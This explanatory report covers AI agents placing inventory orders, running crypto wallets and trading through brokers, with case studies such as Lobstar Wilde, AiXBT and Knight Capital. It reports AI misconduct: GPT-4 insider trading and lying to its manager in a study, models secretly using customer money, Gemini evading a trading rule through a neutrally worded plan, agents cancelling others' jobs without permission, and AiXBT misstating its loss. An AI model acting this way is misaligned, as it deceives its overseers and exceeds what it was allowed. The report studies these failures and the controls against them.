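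An agent can still correct mistakes that a formula can't detect. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a test using H&M sales data in which a formula recommended ordering no more of a strap top because 936 units were supposedly on their way. A Gemini agent worked out that some of those orders must have been lost, estimated the true stock at 390 and ordered 210 more. In another case, though, the agent kept revising its forecast to fit patterns in a few weeks of sales. It might be sensible to let the formula set the usual order and have the agent check the formula's inputs for errors.

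### When every agent prepares for the same storm

Joo and colleagues mainly wanted to know how agents would respond to a warning that might be wrong. On day 11 of their simulation, all four companies learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port. A closure would last three days and deprive the importer of about 12 units of incoming stock. On day 15, an update raises the probability to 70% or lowers it to 30%.

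Preparing in proportion to the risk means adding 6 units, half of 12, to the importer's target and none to the retailer's or wholesaler's. In the simulations, a buffer of only 3 units worked best. Most of the language models ordered far more than this. The table shows the extra orders across the whole chain when the update raised the risk to 70%, and the average effect of the warnings on total cost.

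| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered | Effect of warnings on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook rule, buffer in proportion to the risk | 593 | 14.0 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 12.5 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 25.7 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 46.8 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33.1 | +169 |

The warnings raised costs on all ten demand patterns for Opus and Sonnet. The smaller increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance. Even when the port actually closed, the warnings didn't measurably help any of the four models.

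Some of the loss came from the wholesaler and retailer, which don't receive goods through the port and so had no direct need to prepare. Most of the models stocked up in those roles anyway. Joo and colleagues tested the effect by having the textbook rule add a buffer at every stage. When the port closed after a stronger warning, the retailer ran out less often, but its extra orders had drained the importer's stock before the closure, and the total cost was higher than with no warning.

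Each of these orders looked reasonable alone. Sonnet's retailer said it was ordering slightly more than average "to build a small buffer". In Duke Fuqua's *The Rise of Supply Chains That Adapt*, the researcher Song expects managers to investigate anomalies and overrule recommendations when necessary, but a manager who saw only the retailer's order would probably have approved it. This is a correlated failure, because one warning caused all four agents to order too much at the same time. Someone would have had to add up the extra orders across the chain to notice it.

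### Checking the whole chain

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of agents can neglect problems that one agent would have dealt with. In one task, Claude models had to write software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who were each assigned one part of the program.

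With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The same model's teams were only 3 points worse at recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, so the gap on one task was a poor guide to the gap on another.

In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data and to fix dangers they found. These differences statistically accounted for about 84% of the gap between single agents and teams, although the evidence from the news task was weaker. Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any part of the program.

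A chain of ordering agents could have the same weakness. Each agent might manage its own stock carefully while none of them compared the chain's total orders with what customers were buying. A company that owns its shops, warehouses and factory could have one agent make that comparison and give it the authority to reduce any order. Independent companies would be much less willing to let an outsider cut their orders. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their tasks involved no stock, delivery delays or separate companies.

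### Competing for the same stock

The agents in those teams shared a goal, but shops that buy from the same supplier may compete for its last pallet. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examined this kind of conflict. In each of four simulated settings, it compared a single agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent.

In one setting, up to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while teams of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30%. Many agents in the larger teams never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission, but Opus 5 agents never did.

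In another setting, agents filled a shared food order or booked a trip together. One person had a special request, which nearly always reached the agent that placed the final order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent committed to the order before the message had entered its context window. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without this change.

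When ten shops' agents order from one warehouse that has stock for only six shops, some could still order the full amount because they haven't read the warehouse's shortage announcement. Others might read it and order more than they need, expecting the warehouse to cut every order. Inflating orders this way is a known cause of the bullwhip effect. A chain of shops could use a single agent to divide the stock, or make each agent read new messages before it orders.

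Paliskara and colleagues didn't test either arrangement with inventory. Their agents shared budgets, calendars and bookings rather than passing orders up a supply chain over many weeks.

### Why a real failure might stay hidden

This evidence includes no public incident in which an AI agent disrupted a real supply chain. Paliskara and colleagues mention real incidents involving groups of agents, including the hijacking of a public wiki, but none in a supply chain. Mona's over-ordering was real, but Andon Café is too small to affect its suppliers much.

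Failures may have happened without becoming public. Excess stock looks much the same whether an agent, a formula or a manager ordered it, and a company can sell it at a discount and blame a bad forecast. The supplier may not know that an agent placed the order. Companies that sell agent services have a reason not to publicize their agents' mistakes, and their customers may not want to admit that they let an agent do the ordering.

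Even a company that investigates could have trouble finding the cause. It might run the agent again on the same sales data and get sensible orders, as Amar's repeated games show. To trace the mistake, the company would need records of the information each agent had when it placed its orders, including orders that failed for technical reasons. Some of those records would belong to other companies.

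## A crypto agent's mistaken transfer

On February 22, 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger about $300 in cryptocurrency tokens and instead sent all 52.4 million tokens it held. A company can often keep a mistaken stock order private, but anyone can look up this transfer because it was made on a public blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many separate computers maintain. The blockchain shows the amount and time of the transfer, but not the reason for the mistake.

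### An agent with its own wallet

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent on OpenClaw, the same harness as in the Melbourne gym case. On February 20, he announced that he had given it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to make no mistakes. Its goal was to turn the money into $1 million, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. But in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he published under the name pashpashpash, Pash says he told the agent to be itself and have fun.

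The agent could trade, send tokens and post on X, and Pash seems to have set no limit on the size of a transfer. He argued that developers should give agents a personality and motivations rather than tell them what not to do.

Strangers soon created LOBSTAR, a memecoin, which is a token that people trade mainly as a joke or a gamble. They gave the agent about 5% of the supply and a share of the trading fees, so its wallet soon held much more than the $50,000 Pash had chosen to risk. When people on X begged for money, the agent bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent it to them and mocked them in public.

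### The crash before the transfer

On the day of the transfer, Pash found that the agent had done nothing for more than six hours. Its conversation record contained a tool name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider rejected every request. Pash had to start a new session.

To guard against lost memory, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important facts to a file when a conversation has nearly filled the context window, then summarises the older messages. The crash happened before that point, and the safeguard also needs a working model. The agent's personality files and notes survived, but it had never written down how many tokens it owned.

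Pash gives this account of what happened next:

1. He told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It relearned its habit of sending tokens to beggars, but not what was in its wallet.
2. An X user called treasure David asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster.
3. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR to send him.
4. Only then did it check its balance. It saw 52 million tokens and assumed they were the ones it had just bought.
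5. It sent them all.

Pash was using an old version of OpenClaw and says its developers have since fixed the bug. OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene* describes a step that can repair damaged conversation records before a session loads. Even without remembering its balance, the agent could have looked it up on the blockchain before buying, then subtracted it from the new balance to find how many tokens to send.

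OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says the agent misinterpreted the request. But according to Pash, the agent understood the request well enough and bought roughly the right amount. He also rules out prompt injection.

### Lost memory or a decimal error

HodlFM quotes a different explanation from an X user called Branch, who suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but sent 52.439 million because it used the wrong number of decimal places. Blockchains store token amounts as whole numbers of very small units. LOBSTAR has six decimal places, so one token is a million units. Software that assumed nine decimal places would send a thousand times the intended amount.

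The main problem with this theory is that the agent sent its entire balance. *Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026) gives that balance as 52,439,283 tokens, and a thousandfold error would have matched it only by a remarkable coincidence. The match with 4 SOL is also loose, because 52,439 tokens were worth between $250 and $442, depending on which reported price is right. Pash could also examine the agent's records, which Branch presumably could not.

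Pash's account doesn't explain why the agent didn't notice that its balance was too large. At the lower price, $300 would buy about 63,000 tokens, and the balance was more than 800 times that. The agent may not have compared the two numbers, or it may have misread the balance, in which case a decimal error could have contributed after all.

Some people suspected a publicity stunt. *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* (Godbole, 2026) quotes an X user who noted that the recipient sold the tokens quickly and moved the money to another wallet. The story also raised LOBSTAR's price. HodlFM found no public confirmation of a stunt, but the blockchain record would look the same either way. The amount, the time (4:32 p.m. UTC) and the quick sale are well established. The evidence for the cause is mostly Pash's own account, though it is detailed and fits the record best.

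### How $250,000 became $40,000

Reports of the tokens' value range from $250,000 to about $450,000. ForkLog and Oramas's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* (2026) both put it at about $250,000 at the time of the transfer and report that it later rose above $400,000. The agent also gave a figure of a quarter of a million in its own post. HodlFM gives $441,788 for the time of the transfer, or about $0.0084 per token. Websites that display blockchain transactions often convert token amounts to dollars at the current price, so reporters who looked later may have seen the higher figure.

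The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes for only about $40,000, a figure Godbole attributes to the transaction site SolScan. Le (2026), in *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User*, reports $50,000 without naming a source.

The quoted price of a token comes from recent trades, which may be small, and the next buyer may not pay it for millions more. Memecoins usually trade through a liquidity pool, a stock of two currencies that software exchanges for one another. In a common design, the amount of one currency multiplied by the amount of the other stays constant, apart from fees. Suppose a pool contains 10 million LOBSTAR and $47,700, which gives a price of $0.00477. Someone who sells n million tokens receives

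cash = $47,700 × n / (10 + n)

| Tokens sold | Value at the quoted price | Cash received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $4,770 | $4,336 |
| 10 million | $47,700 | $23,850 |
| 52.4 million | $250,000 | $40,000 |
| 500 million | $2,385,000 | $46,765 |

In a sale of 52.4 million tokens, the first million brings in more than $4,300 and the last million only about $125. The pool contains only $47,700 in cash, so no sale can bring in more than that.

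This example uses an invented pool size, chosen to match the reported $40,000, and the real market was more complicated. In the example, the sale would cut LOBSTAR's total value to about $120,000, but HodlFM reports that it fell only to around $600,000 before recovering. Other traders may have bought as the price dropped.

### What the mistake cost

In the formula for failure exposure, L should be what Pash could have got for the tokens if the agent had kept them. The recipient's sale suggests that selling immediately would have brought about $40,000. Waiting might have brought more, especially as the price peaked at $0.01534 the next day, according to CoinMarketCap's *Lobstar price*. The tokens were then worth about $804,000 on paper, but publicity from the mistake had helped to raise the price. By June their paper value was about $17,000. The best single estimate of the loss is therefore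 $40,000, although Pash had paid for very few of the tokens himself.

He may even have come out ahead. The publicity led to heavy trading, which earned the wallet more fees, and Pash says it held over $300,000 by the end of the day. Any of that held in LOBSTAR would also have been hard to sell at the quoted price. A company whose agent sent $250,000 in ordinary dollars to the wrong person would lose the full amount, and probably wouldn't earn it back from the publicity.

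### Why nobody could reverse it

The computers that maintain a blockchain accept a transfer if the sender has signed it with the wallet's secret key and the wallet contains enough tokens. The agent had the key and the tokens, so the transfer was valid. The computers don't check whether the sender meant to send that amount, and no bank or administrator can cancel a confirmed payment. After the transfer, only the recipient's key could move the tokens.

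A card payment goes through banks and a card network that keep their own records and can correct them, for example through a chargeback. The merchant also has an account in a known name, whereas a blockchain address can belong to anyone.

Crypto payments can sometimes be recovered. The recipient can send the money back, and issuers of some dollar-backed tokens can freeze them. But treasure David sold the LOBSTAR within about 15 minutes, so other people then owned it. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, found no sign that anyone had reversed the transfer.

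### The missing controls

An instruction to make no mistakes doesn't prevent any. Software outside the model could have stopped this transfer in several ways.

| Control | Effect on the transfer | When it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A cap of $500 per transfer | Blocks it | The agent makes many smaller transfers |
| A balance check before and after buying | Reduces it to the tokens just bought | The agent sends tokens without buying any first |
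| A 24-hour delay for large transfers | Gives Pash time to cancel | Nobody reads the alert |
| A second approval for large transfers | Holds it until Pash agrees | Pash approves without reading the amount |

A cap in dollars depends on a reliable price, which a thinly traded token may not have. A cap of 1% of the wallet's LOBSTAR would not need a price, and it would have allowed about 524,000 tokens, more than enough for a $300 gift. The wallet would also need a daily cap, because an agent could still give away $50,000 by sending $500 to each of 100 people.

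Chloe recommends that the software check the wallet balance whenever a session restarts. The check would use almost no resources and wouldn't interfere with the agent's normal gifts. The agent would have had its balance of 52 million tokens available before it replied to anyone, but it would still have had to use that information correctly. Ordinary code could more safely calculate the difference between the two balances and set the amount.

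A delay works only if someone can cancel the transfer while it is pending. Pash learned of the mistake when people on X began tagging him, and by then the tokens were gone. The delay should apply to payments to outsiders but not to trades, because a trader who waits a day may miss the price.

The wallet can enforce a second approval by requiring signatures from two keys, one of which the agent doesn't have. The approval screen should take the amount from the transaction, because the agent's figure may be wrong, as Operator's was for the eggs. Chloe reports that some developers let agents make small payments alone but require an extra signature or a delay for payments above a threshold.

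Pash could also have kept less in the wallet. He had accepted a risk of $50,000, but the strangers' gift increased the amount at risk without any decision by him. Software could regularly move anything above a set amount to a wallet the agent can't use. The company Edge & Node argues that agents with live wallets and no hard limit on transaction size are dangerous even if this transfer was a marketing ploy.

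### The AiXBT loss

On March 18, 2025, AiXBT, an agent that posts commentary on crypto markets, lost about 55.5 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), worth between $100,000 and $106,000. Outsiders caused this loss deliberately, but reports conflict on how they did it.

The agent's maintainer said that someone had gained access to a dashboard for running the agent, and denied that anyone had tricked the agent itself. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* gives a similar account but calls it alleged. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) says the attacker apparently coaxed the agent through social media posts, but notes that there was no detailed technical explanation yet. PointGuard AI's *AI Trading Bot Manipulated Into Six-Figure Loss* states outright that outsiders manipulated the agent and did not break into the system, but the company sells security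 for AI systems.

The maintainer was in the best position to know what happened, but also had reason to prefer the dashboard explanation. Better login security could fix a compromised dashboard, whereas an agent that strangers can persuade to send money is unsafe whenever it reads their posts. A transfer cap or a second approval could have limited the loss in either case, provided the attacker couldn't switch it off from the dashboard.

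AiXBT's own statements don't settle the matter. According to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, the agent first said it "got baited" and at one point put the loss at 30 ETH. When the maintainer contradicted it, the agent promised better security after a server move. Lobstar Wilde was also unreliable about its own mistake. It said it had tried to send "four dollars", but the request was for 4 SOL, worth about 80 times as much.

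AiXBT's loss was probably larger than Lobstar Wilde's, although headlines put it at less than a quarter of the size. The ETH market is large enough that a thief could sell 55.5 ETH at close to the quoted price and get around $100,000, whereas treasure David got $40,000 for his LOBSTAR.

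## Trading in financial markets

Lobstar Wilde held the key to its own crypto wallet, so nobody could block its transfer. An agent that trades shares has to send its orders through a broker, which can refuse them. In 2026 several US brokers began to accept orders from their customers' agents, though the limits they set differ widely.

### Which brokers let agents trade

*Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (Inskip, 2026) reviewed 14 US brokers and found that seven had opened an official connection for AI agents, all within the year. The connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to use outside tools. None of them lets an agent withdraw money, so an agent can lose a customer's savings through bad trades but can't transfer them to someone else.

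| Broker | Can the agent trade without approval of each order? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | Only in its Autonomous Trading feature | A separate pot of cash, with no borrowing or short selling |
| Webull | Only through tools outside its hosted service | $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order by default on its local server |
| Robinhood | Yes, by default for outside agents | A separate account |
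| Public | Yes, once the customer approves a strategy | No cap the customer can set |
| tastytrade | Yes, after a dry run of the same order | $50,000 of buying power per order by default |
| Moomoo | Yes, unless the customer requires approval | None specific to agents |
| TradeStation | No | The customer confirms every order |

In July, Interactive Brokers required customers to review every instruction an AI drafted. By October, customers could let agents submit orders without approving each trade, as Bulusu (2026) reports in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*. To qualify, a customer must approve at least ten of the agent's drafts over two weeks. That is a short trial, since an agent that gets 5% of its trades wrong has a 60% chance of drafting ten good ones in a row.

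The dry run at tastytrade produces a code that expires after 60 seconds and works only for the order the agent previewed, so an agent can't preview an order for one share and then buy a thousand. But the agent requests and uses the code on its own, and tastytrade says this is not human approval.

Robinhood has the largest reported number of agent accounts. The Information reported more than 70,000 in early July, many of them for experiments. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports over 150,000 by late September, or about 0.5% of Robinhood's customers. Roberts also reports that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 times per account, so the figure may well include requests for prices and other data.

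Robinhood then started offering its own agent to customers without technical skills. Roberts writes that users can limit how much it trades at a time, but Inskip found no cap on order size that Robinhood itself enforces. Either way, the separate account limits the loss to roughly what the customer put in. Robinhood (2026) warns that agents' strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time.

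Professional investors seem more cautious than these retail customers. Traders told St. Clair (*Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, 2026) that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would protect their jobs for a while. *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that the fund manager Acadian uses AI to execute trades but keeps people overseeing it.

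A customer who approves every order can still approve a poor one. Inskip expected USO, an oil fund, to rise from about $128 to $140 within two weeks, and asked Claude to draft an options trade that would profit from the rise. Two versions with expiry dates a week apart cost almost the same, about $2.80 a share. Claude chose the later one, partly because it offered an extra week for the same price. Inskip worked out that if USO reached $140 on schedule, the later version would be worth about $6.30 a share and the earlier one $8.30, a difference of $200 on a standard 100-share contract. The extra week would have helped if the rise had come late, but it didn't suit Inskip's forecast. Someone who couldn't price options would probably have approved the trade.

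### Live contests

Traders usually test a strategy by running it on past prices. ThinkAdvisor (2026) points out that this doesn't work for language models, because a model asked how it would have traded in March 2020 has already been trained on what happened that month. Sury describes a paper in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* in which the best-performing agents lost at least half their performance when tested on periods after their training data ended. Researchers have therefore turned to testing agents in live markets.

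In October 2025 the AI company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each for the first season of Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains the rules. The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. These contracts have no expiry date and let a trader bet on a price rising or falling. Every two or three minutes each model received prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news. It could open, hold or close a position, and had to state an exit plan in advance. It could also use leverage to take a position larger than the money behind it.

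The season lasted about 17 days. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the six lost almost 30% of their money. Nof1's account of one trade shows how quickly leverage could change the standings. On the second day, with $10,259 in its account, Claude took on about $67,000 of bitcoin exposure. It held the position through 443 consecutive decisions and closed it at a profit of about $1,800 when bitcoin reached the target price. The account was then up 23%, but two weeks later it was down 42%.

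Leverage also multiplies trading costs, because exchanges charge fees on the full position. If the fee is 0.05% each way, opening and closing a $67,000 position costs $67, or 0.65% of Claude's account. Ten such trades a day would use up 6.5% of the account. In Nof1's early trials, fees affected the results more than anything else, because the models kept taking gains too small to cover the fees. Nof1 changed the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades, so the published results partly reflect its instructions.

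A second round, called season 1.5, moved to US shares. Eight models traded with $10,000 each from November 20 to December 3, 2025, according to the student project *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*. 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026) reports that only Grok 4.20 made a profit. By May 2026, Nof1 was preparing another season.

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a longer contest that began in April 2026. Ten models started with $100,000 each and traded currencies, precious metals and a US share index for six weeks. The school used live prices but doesn't say whether the money was real. Returns ranged from 9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek, although one passage ranks Kimi first. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, and Claude and DeepSeek were among the biggest losers.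 Qwen, Kimi and ByteDance's Seed did best and made 500 to 800 trades each.

### Skill or luck

A few weeks of returns can't show which of these models trades well. Investors often measure skill with the Sharpe ratio, S, which is the average yearly return above the interest on cash, divided by the yearly volatility. Over T years, a skilled trader's expected gain grows in proportion to T, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of T. The gain reaches two standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out luck, when

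T = (2 / S)²

A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good for a fund, needs four years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 2, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A trader with a ratio of 2 needs one year, and a model tested for only 17 days would need a ratio above 9.

Luck could easily have produced Qwen's 22% gain. If the models had no skill and their accounts typically moved 8% a day, the standard deviation of their returns over 17 days would be about 33%, and each model would have a 25% chance of gaining at least 22%. If the six models' results were independent, the chance that at least one gained that much would be about 82%. The true chance was probably lower because they were all trading the same six coins, but it would still not be surprising for the best model to gain this much.

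The rankings also changed between contests. DeepSeek came second in the first contest and last in the Hong Kong one. Qwen models came first in both, but a random ranking in Hong Kong would have given their developer a one in ten chance of winning again. Qwen also lost money in the round with US shares. All these models are now old, and Nof1 itself warned against treating its season as proof that one model trades best. The contests are more useful as evidence of how models go wrong.

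In Nof1's early tests, the prompt stated that prices were listed from newest to oldest, but several models still read them in the opposite order. They would have mistaken a falling price for a rising one. A broker's size limit would not have caught the resulting trades, because a purchase based on misread prices looks like any other purchase.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading caused large losses long before language models. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US shares, sent millions of unintended orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the failure in its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

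Knight's order router took a customer's order and divided it into smaller ones for different exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer had all the shares. The failure then developed over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.
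3. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. On August 1, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending orders after customers had received their shares.

If a customer wanted 100 shares, the server could buy them and then keep buying. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without having them. It lost more than $460 million.

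Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the failure, because its system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened. But the company hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. After the failure began, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

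Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. The limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders, so the position grew to thousands of times that size. People had to monitor positions on a screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight's trading affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during those 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

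### What the market access rule requires

The rule, from 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. They must have controls designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders whose price or size looks wrong, or that appear to duplicate earlier ones. Other controls must ensure compliance with the law. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive certifies them every year.

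The rule covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker, so it should also apply to orders from a customer's AI agent. The table lists safeguards that the SEC found missing or inadequate at Knight, and how well each would work on an agent.

| Safeguard | With a customer's agent |
|---|---|
| A capital limit that blocks orders automatically | Works equally well, because it checks only the amount |
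| Blocking duplicate orders | Catches exact repeats, but may miss a second attempt for a different quantity |
| Comparing orders sent with orders received | Works for "buy $200 of Ford stock", but an instruction to look for opportunities overnight gives no amount to compare |
| Testing before release | Proves less, because the same model can act differently on the same input |
| An emergency stop | Works if someone is awake to use it |

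Even a working emergency stop may be incomplete. Inskip notes that when an Interactive Brokers customer revokes an agent's access, orders the agent has already placed stay in the market, and the customer has to cancel them separately.

The capital limit protects the broker and the market more than the customer. An agent could lose all of a customer's $5,000 without coming near a limit meant to keep a large broker solvent. Customers need their own, lower cap, but Public doesn't let them set one.

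Knight had also fixed an earlier error too narrowly. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. A company does much the same when it responds to an agent's mistake by just adding a line to the prompt.

### Illegal trades of an ordinary size

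An agent can also break the law with an order that passes every check on size and price. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio for a fictional firm. The firm's manager demanded better results, and a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. In most runs, GPT-4 recognised that acting on the tip would be insider trading, bought the shares anyway, and gave the manager a different reason for the purchase.

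GPT-4 is long obsolete, and the researchers designed the situation to tempt it, so the result is a poor guide to what current agents do at a broker. Later researchers have used the scenario to test ways of catching such lies. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a simple detector on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers across their tests, which included concealed insider trading. They still did not consider it a robust defence. A broker also couldn't use it on customers' agents, because the broker sees their orders but not the models' internal activity.

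*Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models playing the head of a financial company would secretly use customers' money to pay the company's debts. The models differed widely in how often they did so, and the expected profit and the strength of regulation both influenced their choices.

Nof1 saw a milder form of evasion in its trials. One version of the software let a model hold its positions at most three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning included complaints about the rule. The model then submitted a new trading plan with a neutral explanation and went back to holding.

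### Many agents on one model

An agent that decides every two or three minutes, as Nof1's did, makes about 20 decisions in the time it took Knight to make 4 million trades. One agent in a small account can't do much damage to a market at that pace. The greater risk is herding, in which many traders make the same trade at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 agents at different brokers each hold 100 shares of a small company, trading at $50 each. Buyers will take 10,000 shares for every dollar the price falls. If the agents reach different conclusions about a worrying headline and only 5% sell their shares, the sale of 5,000 shares lowers the price by 50 cents.

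Suppose all 1,000 run on the same model, and 60% of them read the headline the same way. They sell 60,000 shares within a few minutes, and the price falls to $44. If the other 400 have orders to sell automatically at $45, those orders add 40,000 shares and push the price to $40. Every sale was worth $5,000 or less, so it would pass even Webull's default cap. Each broker sees a few customers selling a stock after bad news, which is normal. This is a correlated failure, and it would be expensive if the headline were false.

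Robinhood's pricing may increase this risk. Roberts reports that customers could choose from three models at launch and that one of them, GPT-6 Luna, was free until the end of the year. Many will presumably choose the free one. Their different instructions should make their trades less alike, but if the model tends to interpret a certain kind of news too pessimistically, all of these customers would be affected.

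The contests provide some evidence about such habits. With the same prompt and data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much more often. Qwen3 consistently took the largest positions. So a mix of models would bring some variety to a market's trading, but if most agents ran on one model, the trading would reflect that model's leanings.

Experiments on herding have produced more reassuring results. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee repeated classic laboratory studies with language models as the traders. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. People often ignore their own clue and follow the crowd, but the models relied mainly on their own clue, so they might cause fewer bubbles than human traders. When told to maximise profit, the models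 could be led to follow others where that was rational.

These experiments test imitation, but the 1,000 agents in the example sell together without copying one another, because they receive the same news and interpret it in the same way. Agents that each rely on their own interpretation can still sell together if those interpretations are identical.

There is a good argument that agents could make markets calmer. If another 300 agents have instructions to buy 100 shares each at $47, they buy 30,000 of the 60,000 shares on sale, and the price stops at $47 without triggering the automatic sales at $45. Agents also work overnight, so they can correct a wrong price sooner than people can. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) found that language models in a simulated stock market could reliably follow instructions to act as bargain hunters, trend followers or market makers, who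 offer to both buy and sell. Simulated prices moved towards the asset's value, but there were also bubbles. Lopez-Lira warns that similar prompts could make agents act alike. The benefit therefore depends on agents trading differently from one another, and nobody has published good data on how much real customers' agents differ.

### Two ways trading programs learn to collude

Trading programs can also learn to compete less, much as Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs learned to keep prices high. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied this in a simulated market where a few programs had information about an asset's true value, other traders bought and sold at random, and the price responded to the total of all orders.

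A trader who knows that a $50 share is worth $60 wants to buy it, but every purchase pushes the price up and leaves less profit on the next share. Several informed traders competing with each other soon push the price close to $60, but if they all buy slowly, the price stays low for longer and each of them earns more. The trading programs learned to trade this cautiously without communicating or being told to cooperate. Dou and colleagues found two separate mechanisms behind this behavior.

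One way trading programs can keep each other from trading aggressively is the threat of punishment, which can also stop sellers from undercutting each other. If the price moves more than expected, a program treats this as a sign that a rival has traded aggressively, and trades aggressively itself for a while. The threat works only when there is little random trading, because otherwise the programs can't distinguish a rival's large order from random trades.

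The other mechanism is biased learning, which needs no threat and also works in noisy markets. Suppose aggressive trading earns $50 or loses $30 with equal probability, an average of $10, and cautious trading always earns $8. A program has correctly estimated the value of aggressive trading at $10 and gives each new result a weight of 10%. After a single loss, its estimate becomes

0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × (−$30) = $6

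Cautious trading now looks better, so the program switches to it. Once it has stopped experimenting, it never trades aggressively again, so it never corrects its $6 estimate, which was too low. If an estimate is too high, the program keeps trading aggressively and corrects it from the results. Only the errors that favour caution therefore last. When all the programs learn in the same way, they all end up cautious and earn more than they would under competition.

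An investigator looking for collusion can test for punishment as Calvano and colleagues did, by forcing one program to stop colluding and checking whether the others retaliate. But if the collusion comes from biased learning, the others may not respond. In both cases, ordinary investors trade at prices that reflect less of what the informed traders know, and no firm can tell from its own records that its program is contributing to the collusion.

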